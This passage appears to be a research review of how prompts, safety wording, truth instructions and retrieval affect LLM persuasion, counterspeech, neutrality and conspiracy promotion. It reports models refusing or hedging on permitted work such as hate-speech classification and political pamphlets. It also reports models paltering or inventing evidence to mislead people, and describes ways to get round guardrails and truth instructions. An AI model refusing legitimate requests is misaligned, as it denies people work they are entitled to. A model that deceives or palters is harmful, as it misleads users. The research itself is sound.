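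Telling a model to be neutral cannot give it facts. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be factual whichever candidate they supported, but their accuracy still differed by candidate.

### When the evidence favours one side

Critics of neutrality worry about false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six systems avoided this on climate change and Nazism, keeping the same position whatever the user's politics. They included systems that refused to take sides on abortion, so a system can stay neutral on contested questions and still take a position on settled ones. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

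But those systems were following their developers' own rules, and Timoneda did not add an instruction to be neutral. Westwood and colleagues did, but their questions were about the most prominent disputes in American politics. Neither experiment shows what happens when a user or company demands neutrality on a question with a settled answer. A model that follows such an instruction literally could weaken a correct answer.

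One argument for even-handedness is that hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and a company can change how its system discusses politics without telling them. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect its users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some views. There is also a practical reason, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people are harder to correct when they believe a model is biased against them.

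One objection to equal treatment of two claims is that it is unfair when one has much better evidence. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers in a pair offer evidence of similar strength. Suppose a user asks for the research showing that humans are warming the climate, then for the research showing that they aren't. An honest model would give much stronger evidence in the first answer and could lose points for it. To get a perfect score, it would have to understate the first case or inflate the second.

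Some of the leftward lean might also be a by-product of accuracy. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. They also note that developers train models to encourage fairness and kindness, and their own data cannot separate the two causes. Accuracy does little to justify much of what they found, because the models favoured one side on questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether the death penalty is wrong and whether people should use gender-inclusive language.

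Anthropic asks Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Someone still has to decide which questions qualify, and the rules can conflict. For example, an accurate answer about climate change may sound liberal in the United States, but Anthropic also wants nobody to be able to tell Claude's politics from its answers.

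Many disputes involve both evidence and values. Whether carbon emissions warm the planet is a question of evidence, while how much people should pay now to protect later generations depends largely on values. An instruction simply to be neutral doesn't distinguish between the two. A better instruction would be to report how strong the evidence is, even if that favours one side, and to give a balanced account of the choices that depend on values.

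## What safety wording and targeting instructions do to the strength of an argument

An instruction in the prompt can change both which side a model favours and how well it argues. In 2024, Bonaldi and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on counterspeech: a short safety passage in the system prompt, and an instruction telling the model which part of a hateful message to answer. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small model from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models argue. But they could change the wording while keeping everything else the same.

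### Adding and removing a safety passage

The researchers wanted a model without safety training, so that deleting the passage would leave no guardrail. They sent 113 unsafe requests to two versions of Mistral's model. Version 0.1 gave unsafe answers to 64 of them and version 0.2 to 20, so they chose version 0.1.

The hateful messages came from Stormfront, a white supremacist web forum. Bonaldi and colleagues selected 227 that contained an argument, with at least one premise and a conclusion, and lightly edited some of them. The model answered each message with and without the passage, which told it to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote fairness and positivity. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers then rated a sample of the 1,626 replies, producing 285 rated pairs of message and reply.

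| Measure | With the passage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Strength as a rebuttal, scored by a trained model | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Safety, scored by OpenAI's moderation software from 0 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.985 |

The difference in cogency was a third of a point, on a scale where a full point can separate one sound reason from several mostly sound ones. If the passage had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The passage barely changed safety, because the replies were already very safe without it. Raters found the replies about equally polite and informative with and without the passage.

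One pair of replies shows how the passage weakened the arguments. Both answered a hateful message claiming that no amount of aid could civilise Black people. With the passage, the model called the message harmful and unethical, warned that such thinking leads to discrimination and violence, and urged everyone to strive for a more just society. The closest it came to giving a reason was an unexplained mention of social, economic and historical factors. It used four sentences, although the prompt allowed two. Without the passage, the model disputed the claim itself, though with a thin argument. It replied that no scientific evidence supports the claim, and that civilisation develops through culture, reason and cooperation.

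The model used phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is crucial to" even without the passage, but the passage made them about 1.4 times as common. Replies written with the passage contained 58.6% of these phrases, and the two sets of replies were the same size.

### Telling the model what to attack

In the other half of the experiment, the model answered either the whole message or one part of it. The part could be the hateful premises or conclusion, the weakest point (the one annotators found easiest to attack), or the stereotype the message implied, such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites".

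| What the model answered | Relevance | Cogency | Informativeness | Repetitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole message | 3.50 | 3.18 | 2.05 | 6.99 |
| Its hateful part | 3.98 | 3.17 | 2.20 | 6.16 |
| Its weakest point | 3.64 | 3.13 | 1.95 | 5.92 |
| The implied stereotype | 3.87 | 3.38 | 2.33 | 8.46 |

Prompts that targeted the hateful part made replies more relevant (p = 0.027) but left cogency unchanged. Some of the gain may come from the rating scale, because the top score requires a reply to mention a specific detail, and a prompt that singles out a passage makes the model more likely to do that.

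Replies that attacked the implied stereotype were rated best for cogency, informativeness and politeness, but they were also the most repetitive. Raters could easily miss the repetition because each saw only a few replies, written under different instructions. Readers would be more likely to notice it if a campaign posted hundreds of these replies. However, the trained model that scored rebuttals ranked them last, perhaps because they answered something the message had left unstated.

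Aiming replies at an argument's weakest point did not make them more cogent either. A small model may not attack a flaw well even if people find it easy to attack. Replies aimed at a premise were more informative than those aimed at a conclusion (2.53 versus 1.71), probably because premises more often contain a factual claim that the reply can dispute.

The effect of the safety passage also depended on whether the model had a specific target. The passage lowered cogency from 3.53 to 2.78 when the model answered the whole message, but by only about 0.2 when it had a specific target, and none of these smaller drops was statistically significant. A specific target may leave the model less room for general denunciation. Without the passage, however, untargeted replies were the most cogent, so targeting seems to have offset the passage's harm more than it improved the model's reasoning. Each comparison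 rests on only 30 to 40 ratings per condition, from raters who often disagreed.

The experiment's guardrail was a piece of text, so the result may not apply to safety training. It compared a safety passage with no system prompt, so another general instruction of the same length might have weakened the replies too. The raters were not counterspeech experts, and nobody measured whether a reply changed a reader's beliefs.

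### Naming the audience

A prompt can also target the people who will read the argument. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for short arguments on political issues, each written once for a female audience and once for a male one. Three refused too often to be included in the comparison. The other ten tended to write warmer, more emotional arguments for women and more direct, logical ones for men.

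For example, when Llama 3.3 argued against a carbon tax, it wrote to women that the tax would raise grocery bills for single mothers, and to men that it would cost jobs in male-dominated industries. Human annotators saw the same overall tendency in Llama's texts, although they often disagreed about individual pairs. Naming an audience can change the reasons a model gives, and here the changes followed gender stereotypes.

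### One prompt or several

Skilled debaters look for the assumptions behind a case and decide which to attack before they write a reply. In *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better when they follow the same steps. The team's earlier system, which used GPT-3.5, had lost to middle school students with debate training in March 2023.

The researchers worked with debate experts to define a good target. It should support an important part of the opponent's case and be rather poorly explained. It may also be an unstated assumption. For instance, someone who wants to abolish homework because it takes up free time may be assuming that free time is more productive than homework.

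GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B wrote counter-arguments on 100 debate topics. In the multi-step versions, the model used a separate prompt for each task: listing the premises, choosing one and writing the reply. Simpler versions skipped the listing and used only premises that the opponent had stated. The one-step versions put all the instructions in one prompt. GPT-4o then compared the counter-arguments in pairs.

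| Instructions | One prompt attacked a more important premise | One prompt was stronger overall |
|---|---|---|
| Find stated and unstated premises, then choose by the experts' criteria | 61% | 65% |
| Choose a stated premise by the criteria | 68% | 56% |
| Choose a stated premise without criteria | 68% | 49% |

Putting all the instructions in one prompt usually worked better than splitting them into stages, although the simplest version showed no advantage in overall strength. A plain request for a brief counter-argument ranked near the top for strength slightly more often than the best multi-step method (76% versus 73%). Its lead was larger in a smaller set of 40 topics that debate experts also rated (81% versus 70%). When the full instructions were all in one prompt, however, they did better than the plain request (65% versus 53%). The advice on what to attack was therefore useful, but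 splitting the work into stages lost much of the benefit.

Ozaki and colleagues suggest three reasons. When a model chooses a bad premise or invents one that the opponent never relied on, the next prompt builds on the mistake. Choosing a premise is also difficult. In the team's earlier work, experts agreed with only 79% of the premises that GPT-4 selected as good targets. Finally, a model that works on one isolated premise can stray from the topic of the debate.

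One of their examples shows this last problem. The opponent defends feminism by citing domestic violence, low conviction rates for rape and the gender pay gap. The multi-step reply disputes only the statistic that American women earn 77 cents for every dollar men earn. Even if that objection is right, most of the opponent's case still stands. The reply to the plain request is vaguer, but it addresses the whole case by claiming that society is already dealing with these problems.

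These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. GPT-4o's rankings also agreed only weakly with the experts' (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the experts agreed only slightly better with each other. Newer models may choose premises more reliably, which would make separate steps less risky.

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a later system that also produces counterspeech in several stages. It revises its replies to make them more effective, without rewarding safety, yet the revisions lowered three of four scores for harmful language. Like Bonaldi and colleagues' result, this suggests that counterspeech can become more forceful without becoming abusive. Automatic safety scores need careful interpretation, however. The software rated even human-written counterspeech as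 fairly offensive, probably because a reply often has to repeat the hateful claim it answers.

### Whether newer models refuse

More recent models rarely refuse a direct request for counterspeech. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R7B to answer about 7,000 hateful messages. Only Command R7B refused any. Its highest refusal rate in any part of the test was 0.9%, and sexist slurs often triggered the refusals.

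The models' replies were also longer and harder to read than those of professional counterspeech writers. The professionals averaged 25 words per reply to one set of messages, while the models averaged between 52 and 122, depending on the model and prompt. The models' replies generally required college-level reading, compared with about an eighth- or ninth-grade level for the professionals' replies. Telling a model to write as a compassionate charity worker made its replies even longer, though easier to read. The prompts set no length limit, so adding one might remove some of the extra length.

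Models refuse more often in related tasks that require them to process hateful text. According to *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused 3% to 32% of requests to rewrite hate speech without the hate. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused to classify 22% of the items in a hate-detection test. The rate fell to 6.5% when the researchers presented the task as judging content instead of producing it. Offensive words can therefore trigger safety measures even when the user is trying to reduce harm.

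How often a model refuses to argue one side of a political debate depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Pauli and colleagues asked for a "convincing argument" aimed at men or women, GPT-5 refused 77% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 43%, and GPT-4.1 refused none. No model refused to write everyday persuasive messages, such as asking a colleague to swap shifts. But in Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 5% of requests.

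The named audience may explain much of this difference. Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and political targeting strategies. Claude may therefore have treated a request to persuade women about a tax as targeted propaganda, but an ordinary essay request as a request for writing help. Pauli and colleagues did not test the same requests without a named audience, so this explanation is a guess.

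Newer models refuse less often in ordinary tests. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna refused fewer than 1% of requests to draft or improve opinion texts. Phan, Kim and colleagues ran Anthropic's political test on several newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%.

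Models still refuse many requests on some subjects. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. Models refused 14% of these requests when the country allowed such criticism and 34% when the country restricted it. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, concludes that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive governments, although the refusal rates alone don't show how this happens.

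Counting refusals has also become harder. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. Ngueajio and colleagues searched for stock phrases, which works well for the older style but could miss many newer refusals.

### Hedging without refusing

A model can also agree to write an argument and then weaken it. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that promotes free expression, found that refusals to write controversial content had declined since 2024, but some models still quietly steered away from what the user wanted. The grading instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define hedging as adding opposing arguments, uncertainty or caveats to a position. Their scale runs from 1, for a clear argument with no caveats, to 5, for a text with so many caveats that its position is hard to find.

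This kind of weakening persists in newer models. In tests by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each added unrequested opposing views or caveats to 37% of their answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 added them to 42% of its answers.

Phan and colleagues also repeated part of Bonaldi and colleagues' comparison on a much more capable model. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to argue for and against 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, with and without Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. GPT-5.5 graded the answers for helpfulness and for equal treatment of the two subjects in each pair. With the instructions, the equal-treatment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, with many answers going from fully to only partly helpful.

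System prompt wording can thus still weaken a requested argument in a recent, safety-trained model. However, these instructions asked for political balance rather than kindness or safety. The grader also counted caveats as unhelpful, so instructions that encourage balance were bound to lower the score somewhat. Someone who wanted an overview of the dispute might have preferred the new answers.

Safety wording can also have benefits that counterspeech tests are unlikely to show. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model without a system prompt to the version on Claude.ai, whose prompt includes safety instructions. The model handled 94.7% of harmful requests safely without the prompt and 99.5% with it. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose only from zero to 0.34%. But refusal rates do not measure the problem that Bonaldi and colleagues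 found, because their model still answered the request and gave fewer good reasons.

Training may reduce the conflict between balance and helpfulness. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward was roughly:

reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

Because the scores were multiplied, the model could not earn a high reward with a balanced but unhelpful answer. For the other half, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. Training raised the model's helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1% and its score for equal treatment from 20.9% to 61.5%. In Anthropic's test, the model stopped refusing requests and mentioned opposing views in 43% of answers, up from 39%. A model can therefore acknowledge the other side and still do what the user asked. However, the graders did not check the facts in its answers.

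## Whether guardrails or an instruction to be truthful stop a model from misleading

Weaker counterspeech might be acceptable if guardrails reliably stopped models from misleading people. In tests by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, OpenAI's default guardrails did almost nothing to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories, while a short instruction to be truthful reduced the resulting rise in belief by about three fifths.

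The project consists of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the January version of the paper, covered three of them. The July version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added the fourth and revised several figures.

### The same theories, argued both ways

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, on subjects such as the Kennedy assassination, the 9/11 attacks, COVID-19 and election fraud. A language model checked that the description expressed real doubt, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants sent the model up to ten messages, then rated their belief again.

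Recruiting undecided people made this comparison possible. If the model had promoted theories to sceptics and rebutted them for believers, any difference in its success could have come from differences between the two groups instead of the arguments.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was about as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's default safeguards, and the results were much the same. This model promoted the theories just as readily, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to lie and invent evidence.

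In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to give strong, specific evidence "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the plot it was arguing for never happened.

| Prompt for ordinary GPT-4o | Belief when it promoted the theory | Belief when it rebutted the theory | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
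| Truth instruction | +4.55 points | about −11 points | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to lie, promotion and rebuttals did not differ significantly in effectiveness, so truth had no advantage. Rebuttals were more than twice as effective as promotion when the model was instructed to be truthful.

The two rows come from separate experiments with separate samples, and average ages in the project's groups ranged from 47 to 59. The rebuttals were only slightly less persuasive in the third sample, which suggests that the difference between the rows isn't just due to that sample being harder to persuade.

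The table also compares a prompt that permits lying with one that forbids it. Most people who ask a chatbot for a persuasive text don't mention lying at all. If a model lies less in response to such requests than when lying is permitted, adding an instruction to be truthful would reduce lying by less than the table suggests.

The GPT-4o experiments also did not include a neutral conversation for comparison, so part of each change could have come from answering the same question twice. This casts more doubt on the size of each effect than on the difference between promotion and rebuttal.

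### Why promotion became weaker

Under the truth instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average change in the other 85.2%, x, follows from the overall average:

4.55 = 0.148 × (−14.4) + 0.852 × x

x ≈ 7.8

When the model did argue for the theory, then, it raised belief by about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 when it was free to lie. The total reduction of about 7.4 points has two parts:

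- weaker arguments: 0.852 × (11.9 − 7.8) ≈ 3.5 points
- conversations in which the model did not take its assigned side: 0.148 × (11.9 + 14.4) ≈ 3.9 points

Each accounts for roughly half. This is approximate because it ignores the researchers' statistical adjustments for participants' starting beliefs. The researchers attribute the reduction largely to the model not taking its side. But they also report that conversations in which it did take its side kept 64% of the usual effect, or about 7.6 points, which is close to the estimate of 7.8.

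The January version made the much stronger claim that the effect of these conversations was 67% smaller than with the ordinary prompt. Its averages don't support that. The same calculation with the January figures gives a rise of about 8.1 points, which is only about a third smaller than with the ordinary prompt.

A propagandist trying to get around the instruction can have a model write posts and discard every draft that argues the wrong way. If the posts worked as the conversations did, the propagandist would keep about two thirds of the persuasive effect. Someone running a live chatbot has less chance to discard replies, because the user sees each one as the model writes it.

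The two parts are also not cleanly separated. A model judge classified each conversation by whether GPT-4o argued for the theory in its first reply. If GPT-4o later argued against the theory, the conversation could still count as promotion and make the arguments for the theory look weaker than they were.

The model may also have refused to promote the theories with the least evidence behind them, so that the conversations counted as promotion covered theories that were easier to argue for. To account for this, Costello and colleagues had the model write an opening reply for each side of every theory, then kept only the theories for which it would argue both sides. In the January version, promotion was still 3.2 points less effective than rebuttal on these theories (p = 0.038). Truth therefore had a modest advantage even when the model cooperated.

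### Why rebuttals kept their force

Rebuttals depend heavily on facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) varied how a model talked people out of conspiracy theories, in an experiment that 1,328 people entered. When the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counter-arguments, its effect was about 7.2 points smaller than the standard version's.

No other change to the conversation reduced its effect on belief by a comparable amount. In one version, asking the AI for the shortest possible replies halved their length and cut the number of claims by about a third. In another, participants were told that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief still fell by 9.1 points.

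Rebuttals of familiar theories probably survive a truth instruction because decades of investigations and official reports supply the accurate facts they need.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether a model's rebuttals of conspiracy theories still work when few facts are available. They ran the test between 3 and 11 days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The model devoted a smaller share of its sentences to facts and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories (by 9.7 percentage points). It used more of them to urge caution while little was known, ask what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommend credible sources.

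The conversations still reduced belief, so an honest rebuttal can work partly by admitting what nobody knows yet. But someone arguing for the belief can also use those gaps in the evidence.

### How true statements still misled

The gunman left no manifesto, had few social contacts and left a sparse, contradictory trail online. A chatbot arguing that there was a plot could state all of this accurately and ask why so little had come out. It would still mislead readers if it omitted that investigators often know little in the first days after an attack, whether or not there was a plot.

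Costello and colleagues think that GPT-4o did something similar when instructed to be truthful. It could not make up evidence, but it could palter, which means misleading people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion.

Their fact-check supports this. In the January version, claims averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy when the model promoted a theory under the truth instruction and 91 when it rebutted one, though the two sets of claims moved people's beliefs in opposite directions.

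Even in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief in the theories rose by 9.7 points with the ordinary prompt and by 8.2 points with the truth instruction. Some of this rise may have been a reasonable response to good evidence. A few conspiracy theories are true and others contain some truth, which would make the claims for them more accurate and more convincing. The researchers used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported claims and did not assume that every one was false. The rise of 7.8 points is therefore an upper estimate of how far true statements misled people.

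Comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it would not expose paltering either. *Machine Bullshit* classes paltering as a form of disregard for truth and measures that disregard partly by this comparison. A model that palters can still score well, because it assigns a high probability to each statement it makes.

### An instruction about presentation

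Giannouris and colleagues tested an instruction aimed more directly at paltering. In one scenario, a family is considering a health insurance plan that caps yearly costs at $8,900 and excludes care outside its network except in listed emergencies. Under a neutral prompt, a model warned that the high cap and the lack of out-of-network coverage made costs unpredictable.

When instructed to increase enrolment, the model mentioned the same facts but gave the opposite impression. It called the plan "predictable, family-friendly coverage", described the narrow exception for emergencies as a safety net and urged the family to enrol that day. It also wrote that the restriction kept premiums low, which was not in the prompt. A text that misleads mostly through true statements can thus also include an unsupported claim, and an instruction to be truthful might remove only that claim.

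The researchers then added a warning against framing bias and omission, which told the model not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The table shows how far the institution's goal shifted the summaries in its favour, compared with a neutral summary.

| Model and measure | With the goal | With the goal and the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, framing | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-8B, emphasis | 0.079 | 0.020 |
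| Llama 3.1 8B, framing | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, emphasis | 0.146 | 0.054 |

The warning removed nearly two thirds of the shift in framing for both models, but its effect on the order of the facts differed between them. Llama still put favourable facts earlier than in its neutral summaries, but by only half as much as before, while Qwen now put them slightly later.

These measurements at least partly match what readers notice. Two annotators compared pairs of summaries with all six facts in front of them. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements where the measured distortion was greatest, and in 14% where it was smallest.

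The test covered only two small models in an unusually favourable setting. The prompt contained every relevant fact, so "do not omit anything" had a clear meaning. In a dispute over a conspiracy theory, nobody supplies a complete list of facts, so the model has to judge which missing fact would change the reader's mind. Combining this kind of warning with an instruction to be truthful is promising, but the conspiracy experiments did not test it.

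### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test of truth because some are hard to prove or disprove. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one correct answer. After answering them alone, people discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned the model an answer to defend and allowed it to give false information.

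In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model always disagreed with the participant in the final conversation, which covered a question the student felt unsure about. It persuaded students 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer and 76% of the time when arguing for the right one, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Overall, students were no more accurate after the conversation than before.

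This agrees with the result for GPT-4o when it was free to lie. Jones and colleagues did not test an instruction to be truthful, so their experiments add evidence that models can mislead people but do not show whether such an instruction prevents it on other subjects.

It might work better on questions like these, since the persuaders almost never misled people with true statements alone. That may be because an argument for a wrong answer in physics usually needs a false step, and a model forbidden to take that step has few other ways to argue for it. A case for a conspiracy theory can instead rest on many suggestive facts. But the researchers found misleading statements the hardest kind to label, so they may have missed some.

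An instruction to be truthful probably limits persuasion least on political questions, where each side often has plenty of true material. The instruction would make a model's claims more accurate, but accurate claims can still persuade. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, was persuasive on British political issues although nearly all its claims were accurate.

The people in these conversations had trouble protecting themselves from being misled. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback on the answers, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded people in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. In the experiment with feedback, students could tell that a consistently wrong model was unreliable. The model had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation.

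Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated the model that misled them by promoting the theories as having stronger arguments, and as being more informative and collaborative, than the model that argued against the theories. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to the promoting model. This may be partly because that model encouraged a suspicion they already had, while the other model challenged it.

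An instruction to be truthful also leaves a model some ways to influence people. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. A model can praise someone's independent thinking without making a factual claim that a checker could mark as false.

### Which models agree to promote conspiracy theories

The fourth conspiracy experiment tested newer models with a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted the theories as asked, but GPT-5.2 mostly did not. GPT-4o's failure therefore doesn't show that guardrails can't work.

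An overlapping group of researchers tested models' willingness to persuade across a wider range of requests (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). They recorded whether a model tried to persuade, regardless of the effect. In August 2025, leading models almost always tried when the subject was a conspiracy theory. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 15% to 20% of requests on conspiracies and on undermining human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the test.

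Whether newer models improved depended on the company. On clearly harmful subjects, such as violence, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade, an improvement on earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attempt rates for successive Gemini Pro releases over the previous year had gone up and down without a trend. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on these subjects also depended on how much it was set to reason before answering, and was about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one. A test of one release is therefore weak evidence about the next, or even about the same model under different settings.

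The January version of the conspiracy paper expresses the danger as a product:

P(model deceives a person) = P(model acts deceptively) × P(model persuades the person | it acts deceptively)

A guardrail that makes a model refuse reduces how often it argues its assigned side. The instruction to be truthful also had this effect, since the model sometimes abandoned its side, and it made the model argue less effectively when it didn't. GPT-4o's default guardrails reduced neither how often it argued its side nor how effectively it did so.

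Suppose a refusal leaves belief unchanged and each conversation without a refusal raises it by 11.9 points. With a refusal rate of 20%, the average rise would still be about 9.5 points. To match the truth instruction's average rise of 4.55 points, the model would have to refuse about 62% of the time.

A model that corrects the theory instead of refusing could achieve the same with far fewer conversations. If each correction lowered belief by 14.4 points, as happened when GPT-4o failed to support the theory, the model would need to correct it in only about 28% of cases. This assumes the effects would carry over to other models and theories, which is uncertain. Still, it gives developers a reason to prefer an accurate answer to a bare refusal when someone asks for an argument for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol already does this in many simulated tests.

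### Undoing the damage

After a model had promoted a theory, participants learned that the model might have misled them. They then talked to a second model, which was given the whole earlier conversation and told to identify and correct each false claim.

According to the January version, the correction lowered belief by 14.6 points among people who had talked to ordinary GPT-4o, which left them about 3 points less convinced than at the start. The result was similar in the experiment without safeguards.

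These were close to the best conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an explicit admission that the first model had been deceptive. Participants also had to pass questions confirming that they understood the deception. Some may have lowered their ratings because the researchers clearly expected them to, or because they resented being deceived. Outside an experiment, people rarely learn that a chatbot has misled them, and anyone who corrects them rarely has the transcript.

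A correction also reaches only the person it is given to, who may already have shared the theory with others. Costello and colleagues therefore had reason to look at sharing intentions as well as beliefs. They cite earlier research in which people's stated willingness to share political articles correlated with what they shared on Twitter, though stated intentions are still a weaker measure than actual posts.

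Corrections may have lasting effects. Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, after police had arrested a second gunman. Those who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people.

A preregistered follow-up to the experiment on Charlie Kirk's killing gave a weaker result. About a month later, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. Talking to the debunking model had no detectable effect on their suspicions about that attack, though those who had talked to it scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. Both follow-ups tested whether a correction carries over to new events, which is a harder test than whether people still accept the original correction.

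### Who would use the instruction

A propagandist will leave out the instruction to be truthful, and a company might accidentally drop it when rewriting a system prompt to increase sales. The first experiment showed that safeguards built into a model's weights can be removed too, though this takes more skill and effort than deleting a sentence from a prompt.

The instruction is more useful to people who want to persuade honestly. A health agency or a campaign against hoaxes could add it to a chatbot's prompt as a precaution against invented evidence, which could discredit them if anyone noticed it. They could expect the chatbot to rebut false beliefs almost as well as it would without the instruction.

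The effects may also differ for people who have already made up their minds. All participants in the conspiracy experiments began undecided. Jones and colleagues found that true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer, so the conspiracy experiments may have recruited the people for whom truth has the least advantage. Firm believers in a theory might resist a rebuttal more, but people with good reasons to reject it might also resist a model's false arguments for it.

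## Whether retrieved evidence improves counter-arguments

Retrieval can supply a model with facts, which an instruction to be truthful cannot do. Readers usually rate arguments written with retrieved documents as better, largely because they contain more facts. But models often stray from the documents, and an argument can still be weak even with documents to draw on.

Hua and Wang's 2018 generator searched Wikipedia. A year later, a system by Hua and colleagues added news articles and a planning step that chose the points before writing the sentences. Yeginbergen and colleagues later tested whether a live web search helps large language models.

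### The same models with and without a web search

The test used two models, Command R+ with 104 billion weights and Mistral 7B with 7 billion. Each model answered each of the 150 arguments twice, once with the results of the five web searches in its prompt and once without them. Each answer was at most three sentences long.

Crowd workers rated a small sample of 75 replies from 1 to 3 for opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness. If the sample included all five replies to each argument (two models, each with and without evidence, plus a human text), it covered only 15 arguments.

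When Yeginbergen and colleagues added up the five ratings, both models ranked highest when given evidence. They conclude that evidence particularly improved relatedness, persuasiveness and factuality. The separate ratings support this for relatedness and persuasiveness, but the highest factuality scores went to Mistral with evidence and Command R+ without it. Command R+ without evidence also did best at opposing the original claim. The researchers report no significance tests for these rankings.

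The evidence seems to have made the small model more factual but not the large one. Perhaps Command R+'s training data already covered these subjects, which came from old Reddit debates, well enough. If so, a search would help it more with recent or local facts, such as the number of visits to a town library, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers compared every sentence of a reply with every sentence of the search results, and counted the evidence as used if a program rated any two sentences at least 70% similar in meaning. By this measure, Command R+ used the evidence in 82% of replies and Mistral in 51%. Similarity doesn't prove that a fact came from the search, since the model could have produced it without the search. Mistral's high factuality score is also odd, because about half its replies had no sentence that met the similarity threshold.

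On controversial topics, models often began by acknowledging the other person's view, even when the prompt told them not to. This took up much of a three-sentence reply, yet raters sometimes scored these more general replies higher than ones that went straight to the facts.

Three model judges scored the same replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human raters best, with a rank correlation of 0.82. All the evaluators put the human texts last, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. This may partly explain why the agreement looks much better than Alali and colleagues found for counterspeech. The evaluators agreed less about the order of the machine-written replies, which matters for judging the effect of evidence.

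### Why the human texts came last

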